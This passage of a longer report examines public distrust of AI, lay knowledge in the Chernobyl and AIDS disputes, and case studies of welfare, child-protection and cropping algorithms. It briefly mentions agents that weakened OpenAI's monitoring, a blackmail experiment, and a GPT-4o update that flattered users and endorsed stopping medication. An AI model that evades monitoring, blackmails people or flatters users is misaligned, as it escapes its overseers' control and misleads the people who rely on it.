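Other parts of Ng's argument are weaker. Distrust has not stopped adoption, as the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in 2026. Americans who oppose a data centre near them mostly cite electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%), which are ordinary objections to a large industrial site, and Ng accepts that these communities have concerns beyond a general dislike of AI. Some warnings that looked like hype now look accurate. Ng's complaint about the blackmail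 story may be right about that experiment, but it is harder to extend to the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring, since they were following routine instructions and nobody had cornered them.

Ng and O'Neill agree more than they first appear to. Ng writes that the industry must be "genuinely worthy of trust", speak truthfully about harms and make sure that the benefits reach everyone. They differ over what to do with the distrust that remains. Ng thinks it slows progress and that training, which he also sells, is a key part of the remedy. O'Neill thinks some of it is useful. Who is right depends on whether a particular distrust is warranted, which has to be judged case by case by looking at the system and its owner, not by averaging across all of AI.

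### What literacy is good for anyway

A course that leaves trust unchanged may still be worthwhile. It can help people use AI for the tasks AI does well and protect them where it fails. For example, the tutorial on training a language model made people less likely to give in to a chatbot's requests.

Fake video is another case. Quinnipiac found that 28% of Americans had shared a video that they later learned was AI-generated. The generations most confident of spotting a fake were also the most likely to have been caught out:

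| Generation | Very or somewhat confident of spotting a fake | Have shared one unknowingly |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Z (born 1997–2008) | 76% | 38% |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 70% | 35% |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 55% | 25% |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 35% | 18% |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 21% | 12% |

The pattern does not prove that confidence misleads younger people, because they see and share more videos and may find out sooner that one was fake. But it is one more reason to begin a course with a test, and lessons that left young people less confident in their ability to spot fakes would help them.

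Knowledge also helps people form an opinion about who should run AI. Seven in ten of those who felt they knew hardly anything about AI could not say whether its leaders represented them, and without an opinion on that, people can neither give nor withhold consent. If a course helped them form one, many would probably become critics, and a sponsor that wanted to inform citizens rather than win customers should count that as a success.

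## What can lay people know that experts do not?

In a literacy campaign, experts teach the public. In two disputes of the 1980s, over radioactive sheep and AIDS drugs, experts also had things to learn from lay people. Lay knowledge here means what people without formal credentials know from living with, working with or being subject to a technology. Sociologists still disagree about how much authority it should have.

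### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Scientists and ministers called the effects negligible. On 13 May the agriculture ministry found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, against an official limit of 1,000, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there for three weeks. Hill farmers could cope with a three-week ban because few of their lambs are ready for sale before late August, but the government then extended it indefinitely.

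*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) traced the three-week forecast to a mistake about soil. Scientists had observed caesium in alkaline clay, which binds it so that plants can't absorb it. On such land, a lamb takes in caesium once, from the fallout on the grass, and then gradually loses it. But the Cumbrian hills have acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so roots take it up and sheep eat it again with the new grass. Researchers had studied peat too, but only for physical properties such as erosion. Scientists took about two years to understand the error. Of the roughly 500 Cumbrian farms first restricted, 150 were still restricted when the paper came out. The last British restrictions ended in 2012.

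The farmers Wynne studied knew about sheep, grass and running a hill farm, and official advice kept failing on these subjects. Wynne doesn't claim that they understood the soil better than the scientists. Some ecologists told him they had known about caesium in peat and had warned the government, so the missing chemistry was probably available from other scientists.

Officials first advised farmers to keep their lambs until the contamination fell. It stayed high, the lambs ate grass that the breeding flock needed, and farmers who waited too long lost their right to compensation. Officials also suggested moving lambs to cleaner grass on the valley floor, but hill farms have little of it, and one farmer said the lambs would turn it into a desert "in days". Another recalled an official mentioning straw as feed, and said he had never heard of a sheep that would look at it.

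The farmers also saw a flaw in one of the scientists' experiments. The scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on fenced plots at different concentrations and planned to compare the sheep from each plot. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the comparison. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

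Farmers also assessed the scientists. Close to the worst-affected hills is Sellafield, a nuclear complex formerly called Windscale, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread caesium over much the same area. Scientists insisted that the new caesium came from Chernobyl, and they had a good argument. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so their ratio indicates a deposit's age. Fresh Chernobyl fallout had about two parts of caesium-137 to one of caesium-134, while material from Sellafield had about ten to one.

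When Wynne asked farmers why they doubted this, many talked about the 1957 fire. At first he thought they had missed the question, but then he realised that the secrecy after the fire was their reason for not believing the authorities now. Some farmers had asked the ministry for measurements taken on the hilltops before Chernobyl. The ministry sent figures from after the accident, and then earlier ones from the coast. The farmers concluded that officials had either hidden the data or never collected it.

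Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. So the farmers' suspicion was partly right. But some also believed that scientists had known all along how long the ban would last, while Wynne thought error and overconfidence better explained the forecast. An institution's bad record is a reason to check what it says, but it doesn't show that a particular statement is false.

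*Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of the book that reprinted the study, called the study's results "hardly surprising", since local people had struggled with the science and distrusted experts. The review overlooks the bentonite experiment. Selection bias is a more serious worry. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* observes that cases where local knowledge did better became "favored sites" for research. Because sociologists tended to study places where experts had blundered, their cases show that lay people can know better, but not how often they do.

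### AIDS activists and clinical trials

The Cumbrian farmers were right about the experiment but could not get anyone to listen. American AIDS activists succeeded, and within a few years some had votes on the committees that oversaw research. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) explains how they gained this influence.

In the mid-1980s activists campaigned for faster approval of experimental AIDS drugs. They then realised that few drugs were waiting for approval, and turned their attention to the clinical trials testing such drugs. Researchers wanted "clean" data, so they excluded patients whose test results fell outside a set range or who had taken certain drugs before, and sometimes threatened to expel those who took other medicines during a trial. Terry Sutton hoped a trial drug would keep him from going blind, but researchers excluded him because he had already tried another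 treatment. His roommate put off treatment to stay eligible for a better trial. Other patients lied to get into trials, or broke the rules once they were in.

Such rule-breaking distorts a trial's results. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 40% to 20%. If three in ten patients in the comparison group secretly take it, deaths in that group fall to 34% (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20), and the drug appears to save 14 lives per hundred patients instead of 20. Researchers would then need about twice as many patients to detect the effect. The activists argued that rules meant to keep the data clean were making the data less reliable, and they knew this because they knew how patients behaved.

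AIDS activists also learned the science. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand. The list grew into a fifty-page glossary for members of his protest group, ACT UP. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first talk to researchers contained errors he would have punished a medical student for making, but said Harrington later became an important contributor.

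The activists won broader entry rules for trials, a wider range of patients, and permission for participants to take other medicines. They gained full voting seats on the National Institutes of Health committees that oversee AIDS drug development. Their campaign also helped extend the official definition of AIDS to conditions that affect women.

Researchers had reasons to give way besides the quality of the activists' arguments. Once activists could discuss a trial in technical terms, researchers felt bound by their own norms to answer them. The activists had also joined an existing dispute. In 1983 the Yale professor Alvan Feinstein had contrasted "fastidious" trials, which exclude anything that might blur the result, with "pragmatic" ones, which test a treatment in the untidy conditions of ordinary medicine. The activists took the pragmatic side and found allies among statisticians. Researchers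 also needed patients to enrol and follow the rules, and activists had a good deal of influence over whether they would.

Their success had drawbacks. Most of the leading activists were white, middle-class, well-educated men, and one activist later said she had represented activists, never people with AIDS as a whole. As the activists learned more, some came to prefer the stricter trials they had once attacked. A gap opened between what Epstein, borrowing another scholar's phrase, calls "lay expert" activists and the "lay lay" activists, who had not learned the science.

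### Four kinds of lay knowledge

Lay people contributed different things in these two disputes, and each kind of contribution needs a different check.

The simplest kind of lay knowledge is local facts, such as how much grass a valley has or how a hill sheep behaves behind a fence. A visiting scientist can check whether a farmer is right about these. Farmers are sometimes wrong, but asking them takes very little effort compared with running a failed experiment.

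It is hard for officials to learn how rules work in practice, because people have reasons to hide it from them. A patient who lied to enter a trial would not tell the researcher but might tell a friend. Workers who have found ways around an AI system they are required to use would probably behave the same way. Officials can check such reports by comparing what a rule requires with what people do, if somebody has told them where to look.

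Views about which risks are acceptable cannot be checked in this way. Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials* describes Delaney, later an AIDS activist in San Francisco, who had taken part in a drug trial that cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet. The researchers stopped the trial because of the side effects, but he thought the cure was worth the damage. A doctor can say how likely the damage is but has no special authority on whether the cure is worth it. Delaney had no special authority to decide this for other patients either, as they may have weighed it differently. Much of the public's dread of nuclear accidents is also a judgment about which risks are acceptable.

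People also collect evidence about an institution's record. Wynne lists questions by which lay people reasonably judge scientists, such as whether their predictions come true, whether they admit mistakes and whom they work for. People can answer these questions without technical expertise. Local people may also remember past events that an institution prefers not to mention, although memories and rumours need checking against documents.

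### Three reasons to involve the public

Daniel Fiorino, who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave three reasons in 1990 for including the public in decisions about risk. The substantive reason is that participation can improve a decision by adding information. The normative reason is that people in a democracy have a right to influence decisions that affect them. The instrumental reason is that people are more likely to accept a decision if they took part in it. *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) lists these reasons among the standard criteria for judging public participation.

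The substantive reason for involving the public depends on participants knowing something useful, while the normative reason applies even to people who know nothing about the subject. The instrumental reason can bring back the deficit model. A sponsor who involves people only to win their acceptance has already decided what the right answer is. Such a sponsor holds meetings instead of lectures but still sees public resistance as the problem and counts the exercise a success if resistance falls. Austria's government came close to this when it held open debates on nuclear power and then wrote its own conclusion.

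Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues interviewed professionals who work on public participation in environmental decisions, and found that the main reasons for participation were instrumental or legal. It is reasonable to hope that people will accept a decision, and a process that gives them real influence may deserve acceptance, but someone has to ask whether anything the participants say could change the outcome. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*, Fiorino wants agencies to treat people "as citizens rather than as subjects", but admits that giving amateurs more say is itself risky.

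### Experts without certificates

If everyone has a right to take part but only some people have useful knowledge, whom to invite depends on which of these is the reason for inviting them. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) accused their fellow sociologists of blurring this difference. They argued that the field had shown that scientists with degrees are not the only experts, but had never said who does not count as one.

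Collins and Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms. They call the Cumbrian farmers experts without certificates. Expertise of this kind comes only from experience that teaches a skill others lack. The farmers had what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise, meaning they knew enough to add to the science itself, and in some respects they had more of it than the ministry's scientists. People with interactional expertise know enough to hold a serious conversation with specialists but not enough to do their work. Most of the public has neither kind of expertise on a given technical question, and neither do most scientists. Collins and Evans put a physicist with no knowledge of the subject in the same position as any other citizen.

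Collins and Evans argue that the scientists needed to learn enough about hill farming to use what the farmers told them, and that the farmers did not need to learn radiation science. Where scientists refuse to learn, Collins and Evans suggest a go-between, such as a Greenpeace scientist. They leave everyone's political rights intact, but treat those rights as separate from the technical work.

They worry about what happens when people without expertise overrule experts. An essay on the AIDSTruth website, which also calls for a "third wave", gives the example of South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki, whose policies denied antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women with HIV. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated in 2008 that South Africa's delay in supplying such drugs had caused more than 330,000 deaths. The example shows how deadly it can be to ignore experts, but it is weaker as an argument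 against involving the public, because the person who ignored them was a president. The Treatment Action Campaign, a movement that included many people with HIV, took the scientists' side and won a court case in 2002 that forced the government to supply the drug.

Collins and Evans do credit ordinary citizens with one relevant ability, which they call discrimination. People can often judge from social knowledge alone whether someone is consistent, has made unreliable claims before or has an interest in the answer. The farmers used this ability when they considered what had happened in 1957.

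### Who should decide?

Wynne's (2003) reply in the same journal, *Seasick on the Third Wave*, attacked "propositionalism", the habit of treating a public issue as a set of factual statements that experts can test. Wynne (2008) said that Collins and Evans, among others, had misread him, and asked whether such disputes are about knowledge or about "concerns and meanings". Officials dealing with the farmers he studied had decided that the caesium was the issue. The farmers wanted to know how long it would last, but they also cared about Sellafield's past and about outsiders taking control of their work.

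Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics at Harvard, raised a related objection in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003). She argued that courts, regulators and political traditions help determine who counts as an expert and on what, so nobody can draw the line Collins and Evans want without making a political choice. She also thought that citizens should take part in decisions, even if they have no technical knowledge to add, to hold experts to account and challenge the questions experts are asked.

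The two sides would handle a decision like the 1,000-becquerel limit differently. Collins and Evans would have radiation scientists and farmers work out together how long lamb would stay above a given limit and what each remedy would cost. Politicians answerable to everyone would then choose the limit. Wynne and Jasanoff would involve the public earlier, when officials were deciding to investigate Chernobyl's fallout and to treat the question of Sellafield's as settled. Neither side proposes putting scientific questions, such as how caesium behaves in peat, to a vote.

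The dispute depends on whether anyone can separate the technical question from the political one before the work starts. In the bentonite experiment this was possible because everybody wanted to know whether the mineral worked, and Collins and Evans's rule would have included the right people. The rule helps less when people disagree about what to investigate. It also requires someone to decide whose experience is relevant, and in June 1986 the ministry did not think to ask sheep farmers. An open invitation might have reached them, but it would also have attracted people with settled opinions and no relevant experience, as Britain's public debate on GM crops did in 2003. Officials therefore have good reason to invite everyone when choosing the question, and to consult people with relevant knowledge, with or without a degree, when trying to answer it.

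## What has lay knowledge added to decisions about deploying AI?

Governments and companies now use AI to decide whom to investigate, which part of a photograph to show and how to answer someone in distress. People affected by these systems, and staff who work with them, have sometimes spotted faults that the designers missed. The effect of their warnings depended largely on when they gave them and who was obliged to listen.

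### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications for irregularities and can pass them to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a machine-learning model that would choose which applications to investigate. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and catch more errors, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

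The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. The team left out gender and nationality, along with postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. It also chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. A high score did not by itself lead to a refusal. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes a procedure in which one employee checked the flag, a second investigated and a third decided.

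In autumn 2021 city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and people who represented them. Members objected to particular variables, arguing that it was discriminatory to treat an applicant's age as a sign of fraud. In March 2022 they advised the city to stop altogether, writing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that running every applicant's personal data through an algorithm was therefore disproportionate. Their figure roughly fits the city's records, since caseworkers flagged about 7% of people and most investigations found nothing.

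The team removed age and some other variables and carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

In May 2022 the team tested the model on recent applications, and investigators checked the ones it flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which show why fairness is hard to define:

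| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first two measures. Dutch applicants did worse on the third because flags on them were more often wrong. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, no adjustment can make all such measures equal. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that each group would bear the same burden of pointless investigations. It retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had made errors. This nearly closed the gap on the chosen measure but widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong.

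The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 live applications until August 2023, and bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to flag a woman wrongly than a man, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. According to the journalists' analysis, it also sent more people for investigation than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding errors. The city reported on Openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to outperform the old method and that the test for bias was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to settle because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' flagging during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

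Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a biased algorithm, and that other parties would have rightly criticised him. His decision was therefore based on the pilot's results. The Participation Council had advised stopping 20 months earlier, but the city went ahead. If the pilot had shown no bias, the city would probably have kept the system without ever answering the argument that scoring everyone to catch 3% is disproportionate.

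Still, the objection got age removed from the model and put discrimination on record as the risk to watch. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, pressed the same point and recommended ending the project that November. This pressure may explain why an inconclusive test was enough to stop it, even though de Koning and others wanted another 12 months of testing.

Ending the pilot did not make the process fair, because the city went back to its caseworkers, and its own tests had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always called the existing system discriminatory.

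### Call screeners in Allegheny County

Unlike the Participation Council, which could only advise, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could overrule the algorithm they used. Since August 2016 the county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The tool uses county records about the family to score, from 1 to 20, the risk of outcomes such as a court removing the child from home. Call screeners and their supervisors see the score but make the decision themselves. They are child protection professionals, but they learned about the tool mostly by using it. Some reran it with slightly different data to work out how it calculated its scores.

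Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child who scored 15 or more. The county then told the team that its data contained errors and supplied a better set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis*, repeated the calculations and got these results:

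| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers who saw the score, 2016–2018 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool, 2015–2016 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The workers narrowed the racial gap by reading each report as a whole. They thought the score relied too heavily on a family's past contact with public services, and Black families had more such contact. In one case, a judge had referred the family of a child who was already in custody. The tool gave a score of 20, but the worker wanted to dismiss the report because an investigation would achieve nothing. In another, the tool recommended dismissing a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed medicine, but the worker wanted to investigate. Most workers were not trying to reduce the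 racial gap, and one supervisor called the result "not the intention, just the outcome".

One limit of the finding is that the first row describes a policy nobody proposed, since the county never meant decisions to rest on the score alone. The researchers chose 15 as the cut-off partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the workers ordered. That is no longer true in the corrected data, where using the score alone would have led to investigations of about 59% of Black and white children, compared with about 47% under the workers' decisions. In the original data, the workers had the smaller gap at every cut-off from 10 up. The correction also reversed the accuracy result. The score looked 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the original data and 2 points less accurate in the corrected data, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was better.

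The last two rows matter most for judging the tool. The gap was almost the same before and after the tool was introduced, so the workers seem to have cancelled a disparity that the score would have added. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, are more favourable to the tool. Using records from 2010 to 2020, they estimate that introducing it cut the gap in investigations by 3.3 points, from about 11, and roughly halved the gap in removals from home. Two of the three helped build the tool, according to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. But *Better Together?* (2025), which reports a field experiment with a similar tool, also found that showing staff the score reduced racial disparity in investigations of low-risk children. Both findings are compatible with Cheng's, since staff and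 score together may do better than either alone, because the score makes decisions more consistent and the staff know what the allegation means.

Screeners used their knowledge on every call, and it changed individual decisions immediately. It had less influence on the tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that input from frontline staff helped shape its policies on using the score, but also that screeners felt the county discounted their feedback.

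### Users who test a system themselves

A call screener sees hundreds of cases and can notice a pattern, but someone who uses a website sees only what it does to them unless they compare notes with others. In a user-led audit, ordinary users deliberately swap examples, invent test cases and publish the results.

The best-known audit began in September 2020, when Twitter users noticed a pattern in the previews that the site made by automatically cropping large photographs. If a picture included a light-skinned and a dark-skinned person, the preview often showed the light-skinned one. Twitter chose the crop with a model that predicted where people would look first. The company had used the model since 2018 and said it had found no bias in testing before release.

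One user pointed out that a few striking pictures cannot establish a pattern, so another ran 92 trials with photographs from a research collection of faces. Twitter's own researchers then ran a much larger test, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). They joined random pairs of celebrity portraits and recorded which face the model picked, 10,000 times for each pair of groups. The model picked white women over Black men 63.5% of the time, whereas an unbiased model would have done so half the time. It favoured women over men strongly and white people over Black people more mildly.

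In the 92 trials, the model had favoured Black faces instead. Yee and colleagues suspect that it responds to contrast. The user's photographs had plain white backgrounds, against which dark skin stands out, while most of the celebrity portraits had dark backgrounds. The users had noticed a real fault, but they needed someone with more data to measure it. If Twitter had relied on the user's test, it could have dismissed their complaint.

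Yee and colleagues also thought equal rates would not be enough, because users had complained that they had no say in how their pictures appeared. They recommended giving people control instead of repairing the model. In May 2021 Twitter began showing most photographs uncropped on phones. Users complained more than two years after the model's release, but their complaint changed the decision within eight months.

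### Flattery and advice from chatbots

Something similar happened much faster with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model. Within days, users posted conversations in which it flattered them and praised plainly bad ideas, including a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It later wrote that its standard tests had looked good and that people in a small trial had liked the new version. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update based on the test and trial results.

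Users had also helped to cause the fault, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. A rating records only whether an answer pleased someone, while the people who posted the conversations could explain what was wrong with them. OpenAI said it would treat such problems as grounds for holding back a release, even when the evidence was testers' impressions rather than a score.

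A company could also ask people before it builds anything. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-day workshop with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic or Latino Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants said that chatbots treated parental pressure, stigma about mental illness and the experience of immigration as ordinary personal problems, and gave advice that did not fit their families. They proposed that a chatbot begin by asking about things like ethnicity and who is at home, instead of guessing. They also wanted it to say at the start what help it could not give.

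A general safety test would probably miss advice that is harmless but useless to a particular family. But the participants rarely considered what could happen to the personal details they offered to share, and they could not agree on what role a chatbot should play in formal care. Thirteen people are also too few to represent all young adults of colour. The workshop took place early and produced design principles rather than a changed chatbot, so there was no decision for the participants to influence.

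### Complaints that went nowhere

Twitter and OpenAI acted because the complaints were public and the fix was easy. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when complaints reach only the office that runs the system. To find people who had been overpaid benefits, the government used a simple calculation rather than AI. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and honestly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging put their income at A$1,000 a fortnight all year, so they appeared to have hidden income while unemployed, and the government demanded money back.

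Anyone given a false debt because their income was averaged could see the error, because they knew when they had worked, and many said so. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but the department neither appealed nor changed its method. The government conceded the point in court in November 2019. A royal commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

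The Dutch tax authority made a similar mistake with childcare benefits, using an algorithm to build profiles of likely fraudsters. Over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and pushed some into poverty, according to the Pulitzer Center. In 2017 the National Ombudsman examined the cases of 232 families and recommended compensation, which took more than two years to arrive. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In both countries, officials tried to disprove people's denials instead of treating them as evidence about the system.

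Officials can also tell people about a system too late for an objection to matter. Amsterdam's elected city council learned of Smart Check in March 2023, when the pilot was due to begin and almost four years after design started. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, thought a plan combining algorithms and fraud prevention deserved a debate, but it was clear to her that the city was informing councillors, not asking them to vote.

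### When lay people were wrong

Some Twitter users also complained that the cropping model focused on women's bodies instead of their faces. Yee and colleagues checked 100 pictures of women and 100 of men, and found at most three in each group where the crop missed the head, usually because the model had picked out a number on a sports shirt or a badge. The sample was small and the researchers worked for Twitter, but the results did not support the complaint. Users probably remembered the few bad crops because they were offensive.

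Several of Allegheny's screeners made a mistake of their own in believing that the tool gave families on welfare higher scores. County documents state that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with lower scores than those of similar families without benefits. One supervisor suggested that the screeners could still be right in practice, since people on benefits may have other records that raise their scores. That is possible, but the screeners could not check it because the county had not taught them how the score worked. Better training would have helped, as the deficit model predicts.

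The county applied the same remedy more widely. In a 2024 review, it set out to "bridge the gap between perception and reality" and described seven discussion groups in which 35 people, including parents and social workers, criticised the tool. The county noted that participants who thought the tool entrenched racism had not seen the evidence that it narrowed racial gaps. That is a fair reply on a factual point, but participants also said that the money would do more good if given to families, and that affected families should have more say in how the county used such tools. Evidence about accuracy does not answer either point, yet the county introduced the whole list of criticisms as concerns that "did not appear justified".

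### What makes lay knowledge usable?

| Who knew | What they knew | When it reached those in charge | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation Council, Amsterdam | Which variables were unfair, and how rare fraud was | About two years into the design | Some variables, not the decision to proceed |
| Call screeners, Allegheny | What each allegation meant | With every call | Individual decisions |
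| Twitter users | Whose faces the crops left out | Over two years after release | Twitter largely stopped cropping |
| ChatGPT users | That the chatbot flattered them | Within days of release | OpenAI withdrew the update |
| Robodebt recipients | When they had worked | From the first letters | Nothing for about four years |

Consulting lay people early helps only if the main decision is still open. Amsterdam consulted the Participation Council more than a year before the pilot, which is early by most standards, but the city had already decided to predict which applicants were suspect. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare and had not applied. Recipients could easily have raised that question in 2019. Lay people also need enough information to be useful. The Participation Council could object to the use of age because city staff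 had explained the variables, while Allegheny's screeners had to guess at theirs.

Complaints about a system have to reach someone who can test them and does not run the system. Twitter's researchers ran an experiment to test a handful of complaints. A benefits office could similarly have an outsider recheck a random sample of disputed cases each month, which would have quickly exposed Robodebt's averaging. Without such a route, people have to go to court. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a lawsuit by a disabled couple, who allege that Allegheny's child welfare agency took their child because of their disabilities. The couple have sued only people, but NCCPR (2026), a group that campaigns against the agency's screening tool, expects a trial to examine the tool as well if the case is not settled. By then the tool will have been in use for a decade.

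The power to stop a system was the main difference between the cases where lay knowledge counted and those where it did not. A supervisor in Allegheny can override a score the same day, while the Participation Council could only write a letter. With a full veto, however, the parents and social workers in Allegheny's discussion groups might have abolished a tool that was narrowing the racial gaps they objected to. A weaker power would avoid some of this risk. An affected group could be allowed to suspend a system until its owner answered the objection in writing and an independent body checked the answer. That would have forced Amsterdam to explain in 2022 why scoring everyone was proportionate.

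Payment matters because the work takes time, and the people who know most about a welfare system can least afford to do it unpaid. Twitter's users did their audit for free, but in August 2021 the company offered prizes of up to $3,500 for finding further bias in the cropping model. The winner, a graduate student, showed that the model favoured slim, young and light-skinned faces. Paid critics can still disagree with those who pay them. Amsterdam gave members of the Participation Council a monthly allowance, and they opposed Smart Check.

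Amsterdam funded the Participation Council and could still abolish it. It did so in January 2024, two months after Groot Wassink stopped the project, because an evaluation had found that the council did not work properly, according to the notice in the official gazette (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The notice did not mention Smart Check. Until it had a replacement, the city planned to consult organisations that represent welfare recipients, with no bylaw governing the consultation.

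## What can the public contribute to governing the most advanced AI?

Welfare recipients, call screeners and chatbot users could criticise AI systems because they had dealt with them at work or in daily life. Lay people have little experience of the most advanced models, often called frontier models, because hardly anyone outside the companies has used them before their release. But lay people have views on how much risk is worth taking, and researchers have begun to measure those views and to bring small groups together to think them through.

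### What people say they want

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. To find out what kind of regulation people wanted, they ran a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent chose between invented proposals in nine pairs, with the features of each proposal varied at random. A proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, came from either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally.

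Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points. The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety a little, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. The published figures imply that when the aims differed, respondents chose safety about 61% of the time and innovation about 39%.

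Because the experiment combined features at random, it shows that a safety aim made people more likely to choose a proposal, whatever its other features. It does not show what people would give up for safety, because no proposal had a stated drawback. Someone who prefers safety might change their mind if the safer rule delayed a cancer drug by two years. The questions also concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not the release of frontier models. Respondents picked whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, and 39% failed a demanding attention check. Neither fact undermines the main result, since safety and innovation came first equally often and attentive respondents preferred safety slightly more.

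The preference was weakest in China, where it was not quite statistically significant. Respondents in China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, did not share the general preference for international rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg measured knowledge of AI with three factual questions, such as which of several companies is an AI company. The 23% who got all three right supported regulation more than the others did, by 0.26 on a seven-point scale, after controlling for age, education, income and several attitudes. They preferred safety to innovation about as much as everyone else. The test is crude and the difference small, but the result doesn't support the hope that literacy will reduce the demand for rules. Social position mattered more to the preference for safety, which was 8.5 points weaker among people with a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial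 job than among people with none of the three.

A much larger American survey comes from Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models and so has a stake in the answers. YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in late 2025. Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three measures, 44% chose putting safety before growth, and 27% chose slowing development, so respondents evidently saw the last two as different. When asked who should decide how AI is developed and used, 15% trusted AI companies, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts.

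### How a citizens' assembly works

A survey records what people think on the spot. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lottery to mirror the population, and its members hear evidence and argue before they recommend anything. Belgium held one on AI in 2024, while it chaired the Council of the EU. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) sets out the steps:

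1. In January, the organisers posted 16,200 invitations to addresses drawn at random, with extra letters to poorer households, which are less likely to reply. Of the 1,170 people who volunteered, they selected 60 to match the population by region, language, sex, education and other traits, with extra places for the young.
2. They paid each member €320 and arranged child care, hotel rooms and interpreters. Only three people dropped out.
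3. On the first of three weekends, members tried out 15 uses of AI, wrote down their questions and put them to experts.
4. On the second weekend, they worked in small groups on themes they had chosen themselves, and heard more experts.
5. In April, a third set of experts criticised the draft. Members revised it and voted on each message separately, and the final report recorded the objections.

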